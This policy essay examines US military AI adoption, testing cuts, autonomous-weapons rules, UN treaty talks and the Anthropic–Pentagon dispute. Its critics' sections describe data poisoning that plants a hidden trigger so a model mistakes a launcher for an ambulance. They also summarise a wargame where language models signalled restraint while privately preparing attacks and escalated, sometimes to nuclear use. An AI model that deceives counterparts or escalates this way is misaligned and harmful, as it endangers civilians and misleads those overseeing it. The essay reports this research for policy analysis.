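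These rules may already have changed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. In the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, scholars at the National Defense University had judged the 2023 version necessary but, given the progress of AI, insufficient. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would legally require human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons.

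Following testing rules also requires people to do the tests. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether equipment works for ordinary units in realistic conditions. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, call it the Pentagon's safety net. Both men used to run the office, so they have some attachment to it. McNamara and colleagues asked for more testing capacity, but two months later, in May 2025, Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half, leaving fewer people to assess software that changes more often.

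The Pentagon also has no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. A benchmark is a shared set of tasks that officials can use to compare models. Without one, two offices can both report that a model passed its tests and mean different things.

The January 2026 AI strategy removed another safeguard. Hegseth ordered that contracts with AI companies allow "any lawful use", without the companies' own restrictions. By February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to this for unclassified systems. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, feared that a company's restrictions might stop a model from working in an emergency. His worry is reasonable, but without those restrictions the military depends more on the law and on its own checks, one of which Hegseth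 had just weakened.

The pace has not slowed since. Soldier Systems (2026) describes a new Super Intelligence Office, named after the administration's term for AI, that is to give soldiers AI tools "at speed and scale". Vincent (2026) reports that an internal memo set near-term deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command two months after Hegseth proposed it. Rodriguez does not appear to have commented publicly on the 2026 strategy, the revision of the directive or the cuts to the testing office.

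### ATLAS and the 40 seconds

In February 2019 the Army asked companies and universities for ideas for ATLAS, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, which would help the crews of ground combat vehicles aim. The Army wanted crews to "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster" than by hand. Nurkin and Rodriguez explained that the AI would speed up the early steps, in which a crew observes and makes sense of the scene, leaving people more time to decide what to target and when to fire.

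Suppose a crew now needs 60 seconds for each target and ATLAS cuts this to 20. If the crew spends the 40 seconds it saves on checking, it handles ten targets in ten minutes, as before. If it skips the checking, it handles thirty. Now suppose the software picks a wrong target one time in ten, and 40 seconds of checking catches half of these mistakes. In twenty minutes, a crew that checks will hit one wrong target on average, and one that doesn't will hit six.

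The Army's goal, as worded, favours the fast crew because the threefold gain covers engaging the target as well as finding it. A crew that used all the saved time for checking would miss the goal. A crew that fears being shot at also has a strong reason to fire first. Maven's operators, too, used faster processing to get through more targets.

After protests from industry, the Army reissued its request in March 2019 with language that stressed human control. Nurkin and Rodriguez saw this as a sign that American institutions respond to criticism. A measurable requirement would have done more than the new wording. For example, the Army could have set a minimum time for checking each target, or scored the system in trials on wrong targets as well as speed.

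Directive 3000.09 might not require a senior review of a system like ATLAS. The Congressional Research Service explains that the directive's definitions depend mainly on the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and in ATLAS a person would still decide to fire. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS would widen the definition to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, which could bring a system like ATLAS under review even if a soldier pulls the trigger.

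## Critics who urge restraint, and how his view compares

Some critics object to the Pentagon's haste in adopting AI, which reviewing more weapons would not end. They mostly respond to the general case for fast military adoption, which many officials and companies also make, and do not mention Rodriguez by name. His record includes replies to some of their objections but not all.

### Talk of a race

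Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. In *Killer Apps*, a 2019 essay in Foreign Affairs, he argued that the real danger is that everyone who believes in a race will rush unsafe systems into use, not that any one country will fall behind.

Suppose the United States and China each want to spend a year testing a targeting system. Each suspects that the other will stop testing after six months, so both do. Neither gets ahead, and both end up with a less reliable weapon.

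Alvin Graylin, a technology executive, and Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, went further in MIT Technology Review in January 2025. They argued that nobody can win an AI race between the United States and China and that the two governments should cooperate.

It is hard to show that the language itself does much harm. The Pentagon halved the staff of its testing office while demanding faster adoption, which fits Scharre's argument, but Hegseth may just have wanted to save money. In 2017, China had its own reasons for setting the goal of leading the world in AI.

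Nurkin and Rodriguez used the term "AI arms race" because it conveyed the urgency of the competition, though they accepted the objection to it. They noted that many people reject the term because AI is not a weapon, and warned that repeating it "will only serve to make it so". On the same page they quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

The term is useful because it makes officials feel urgency, but that same urgency might lead them to cut a trial short. Writers can admit that a term does harm and still think it worth using, but Nurkin and Rodriguez needed to weigh the harm against the benefit, and they didn't. They also had a good substitute in "competition", the word they used through most of the paper.

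The inconsistency is fairly minor, because the same paper also suggests working through the G20, and with China among others, on standards for data and accountability. That advice assumes more than one side can gain. Rodriguez's later joke about "speaking Chinese" is a worse example of race language, because he offered no such qualification. His case for reform would lose little without such language, since the Pentagon's slowness is a problem whether or not anyone calls the competition a race.

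### Reliability and security

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, made a more technical objection in 2024. In *Mind the Gap*, she and two co-authors argued that the military should keep its AI separate from commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on text and images from the internet, including personal information, and an enemy can tamper with that material.

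An attacker could, for example, publish thousands of pages that pair a certain marking with the word "ambulance". If a developer trains a model on those pages, the model may work normally until the marking appears on a missile launcher, and then mistake the launcher for an ambulance. Testers who don't know about the marking are unlikely to find the fault.

This objection challenges a central part of Rodriguez's programme, since he wants officials to prefer commercial products, but it applies more strongly to some products than to others. A program that schedules aircraft repairs can make mistakes without killing anyone, and a small image-recognition model that engineers train on the military's own pictures is less exposed to tampering.

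Newer evidence suggests that testers could also badly misjudge a model if they only watch it play without a deadline. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises, some with a deadline and some open-ended. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its open-ended games against other models, but only two of its six games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games, but won six of its eight games with a deadline.

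These figures suggest that a model's record in one kind of situation may be a poor guide to what it does in another, and war produces many situations that testers did not foresee. But the figures are for winning games, so they don't measure how often a weapon would misidentify a target.

Defenders of military AI can fairly answer that frightened soldiers make mistakes too, and that AI guidance has helped Ukrainian drones reach their targets much more often. But a person had usually chosen those targets, and better guidance is no improvement when the target is wrong.

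Nurkin and Rodriguez wanted more safety research, and they wanted testers to check whether a system favours one group over another as well as whether it works as designed. On machines that escape human control, they quoted Eric Schmidt's assurance that people would simply "unplug Terminator", and mentioned a "big red button" that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had developed to stop a runaway system. They doubted that this would reassure anyone who wants a ban. They were right to doubt it, because an off switch cannot undo a strike that has already hit civilians.

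Rodriguez does not appear to have said whether commercial foundation models should help choose targets. The software commission's proposal for better simulations would catch some faults in commercial code, but it doesn't address Khlaaf's argument that the military shouldn't build on such models at all. Until someone answers that argument, the Pentagon has good reason to buy commercial AI freely for offices and workshops but much more cautiously for weapons.

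### Escalation, and a wargame between language models

Even reliable software could make a crisis more dangerous if it gives leaders less time to tell an accident from an attack. Nurkin and Rodriguez themselves expected new military technology to arrive before governments had agreed on rules for it, or even discussed them, and thought this gap could lead to unintended escalation, miscalculation or a pre-emptive attack.

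Payne tested how language models behave in such a crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both countries in the game had nuclear weapons. One had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader willing to take risks.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and action did not have to match, so a model could signal restraint while preparing an attack. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from thirty actions, ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war, each described in words without a number for its severity. Occasionally the program replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected model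 was told it was an accident.

No model ever chose to give way or withdraw. At most, a model under pressure reduced the level of violence. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply, and when both sides found each other's threats credible, the conflict sped up. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. One model was passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it would otherwise lose.

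Payne's 21 games are a small sample, especially when divided among three models and seven scenarios. Every game produced a winner, and 86 per cent ended in a knockout, so the rules may have made compromise look like defeat. No people played the same games for comparison. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues that found language models more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses also changed easily with how the researchers framed the scenario. Payne adds that simulations like his are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what they know of human reasoning.

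The experiment also differed slightly from a test of speed, because its deadline gave the losing side a reason to gamble before time ran out but did not shorten the time anyone had to think. The results are therefore a good reason not to let a language model run a crisis, and a reason for leaders to be wary of its advice, but they are weaker evidence that faster software makes human leaders reckless. Software that interprets radar data sooner could give a president more time to decide, as long as nobody uses that time to act sooner.

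Nurkin and Rodriguez mainly proposed using wargames to address this kind of problem. They wanted the Pentagon to use AI in its simulations, and to study why commanders resist a model that does not do what they want. Their example was Paul Van Riper, a retired general who played the enemy in a 2002 exercise and sank much of the American fleet, after which the organisers restarted the exercise under tighter rules. Running wargames more honestly would help officials spot dangerous systems early. Rodriguez has therefore named the danger of escalation and offered a way to study it, but the paper's proposals for governing AI contain nothing specific to limit it in a crisis, such as a hotline or a rule that keeps AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

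### Should some weapons be barred whatever rivals do?

Some critics would still object to autonomous weapons that passed every test. Human Rights Watch argued in its 2025 report *A Hazard to Human Rights* that such weapons offend human dignity because a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes.

A ban on autonomous weapons is harder to defend if such a weapon would kill fewer bystanders than a tired gunner, because the bystanders would then have a strong reason to prefer the machine. A government facing invasion may also refuse to give up a weapon that the invader is using. Advocates of a ban can reply that states gave up chemical weapons even though some of their enemies kept them, and that a rule that lapses whenever a rival breaks it won't protect anyone for long.

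Many governments support the advocates of restraint. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 countries backed a binding agreement by the middle of a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that 163 countries had voted for a resolution on the subject in October. During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

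The conference still failed to start treaty negotiations. It was part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which makes decisions by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority had supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on the last morning, delegates were considering a weaker text, which proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

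*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, confirms that nations agreed to two more years of talks on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty.

Løvold, whose publisher Lex International campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States equally in his headline. He writes that both countries weakened the text during the week, but that the objections on the last night came from Russia. Activists who spoke to the Associated Press blamed both. The United States was at least content with a result that leaves it free to develop these weapons.

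Nurkin and Rodriguez proposed a limited agreement that might stop short of a ban, but this is closer to the campaigners' position than it seems. The text that Russia rejected could have banned some autonomous weapons and only restricted others. Nurkin and Rodriguez also wanted governments to act before a disaster. They called the agreements on chemical and nuclear weapons "expensive victories" because governments had reached them only after seeing what the weapons did to people.

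They differ from Human Rights Watch over whether any weapon is wrong regardless of what rivals do. Their governance proposals include no weapon that the United States should give up even if China kept it. But they said an agreement would require American leadership, and the American delegation in Geneva fell well short of what Rodriguez recommended in 2019. He does not appear to have commented on the talks.

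### Responsible practice as a way to go faster

Some people who want faster adoption think safeguards help bring it about. A prominent example is Michèle Flournoy, the Pentagon's policy chief from 2009 to 2012. In *Building Trust through Testing*, a 2020 report, she and two co-authors called on the Pentagon to rework its testing for machine learning. In a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, she urged it to speed up adoption of responsible AI, meaning AI that is lawful, reliable, traceable and under human responsibility. Flournoy co-founded a consulting firm that advises technology companies, so she has a financial interest much like Rodriguez's.

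She argues that officers don't use equipment they distrust, and that good evidence is the best way to win their trust. One example is the warship captain who put off an AI update during the fighting with the Houthis.

But trust is not a reliable guide to a system's quality. A commander can come to rely on a poor system after an impressive demonstration, or may leave a good system unused because of a rumour. Flournoy's argument works best when a system is sound but people doubt it. When a system is unsound, testing rightly slows its adoption.

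Rodriguez is close to this position. The software commission he directed asked for more testing capacity, and in 2019 he and Nurkin called safety a competitive advantage. He and Flournoy differ largely in emphasis. Flournoy treats testing as one of the main ways to get software used, while Rodriguez, when he speaks for himself, talks about contracts, budgets and paperwork.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

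A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested these ideas in practice. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts it from an appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On February 24, Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept a contract allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic refused. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

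Two courts have since reached different results. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an August ruling for Anthropic by Judge Rita Lin. She held that the Pentagon could reject the company's terms and choose another supplier, but could not label the company a security risk and tell military contractors to stop doing unrelated business with it. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk.

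On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Both sides had a reasonable concern. Emil Michael worried about emergencies, and the Pentagon can also argue that the law and elected officials should decide what the military does. Anthropic can argue that a company is free to decide what it sells, and that a government with other suppliers can buy from them instead.

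The dispute gives limited support to each of the wider positions. Claude had reportedly helped Maven process five times as many targets a day, so by insisting on unrestricted use the Pentagon gave up a tool it was already using, even though its policy was to adopt AI quickly. The dispute also weakens Flournoy's argument that safeguards speed adoption, which holds only when the buyer wants them. Anthropic's limits did not make the Pentagon trust it more, and three competitors accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified systems. For advocates of restraint, the dispute shows that a supplier's contract is a weak way to limit weapons, since the military can change suppliers. A law would bind the military whichever model it bought. The dispute does not show whether Claude, or any other model, is reliable enough to choose targets.

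Rodriguez does not appear to have taken a side, and the 2019 paper addresses the matter only indirectly. Nurkin and Rodriguez told technology companies that they could support national security without working on weapons, and praised Google for helping the Pentagon detect deepfakes after it had given up Maven. They also quoted with approval Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's suggestion that companies working with the military might help shape how it uses their technology. They didn't say whether a company should be able to write limits on that use into a contract.

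### The three positions side by side

Rodriguez's entries in this table come mainly from the 2019 paper and the software commission he directed, because he has said little about these subjects on his own.

| | Rodriguez | Middle position (Flournoy) | Advocates of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main danger** | American forces adopt AI too slowly to stay ahead of China | Forces lack AI they can trust, or field AI that fails | Governments rush into unreliable weapons, escalation and killing without human control |
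| **Role of testing** | Necessary, but the Pentagon needs the capacity to do it faster | A main route to adoption, because officers use what they trust | Necessary, but some weapons would be wrong even if they passed |
| **Autonomous weapons** | Regulate particular uses; use international norms to slow lethal ones | Permit them with testing and human responsibility | Ban some and strictly limit the rest |
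| **International agreements** | A limited agreement under American leadership, possibly without a complete ban | Useful alongside faster adoption | A binding treaty, without waiting for every military power |
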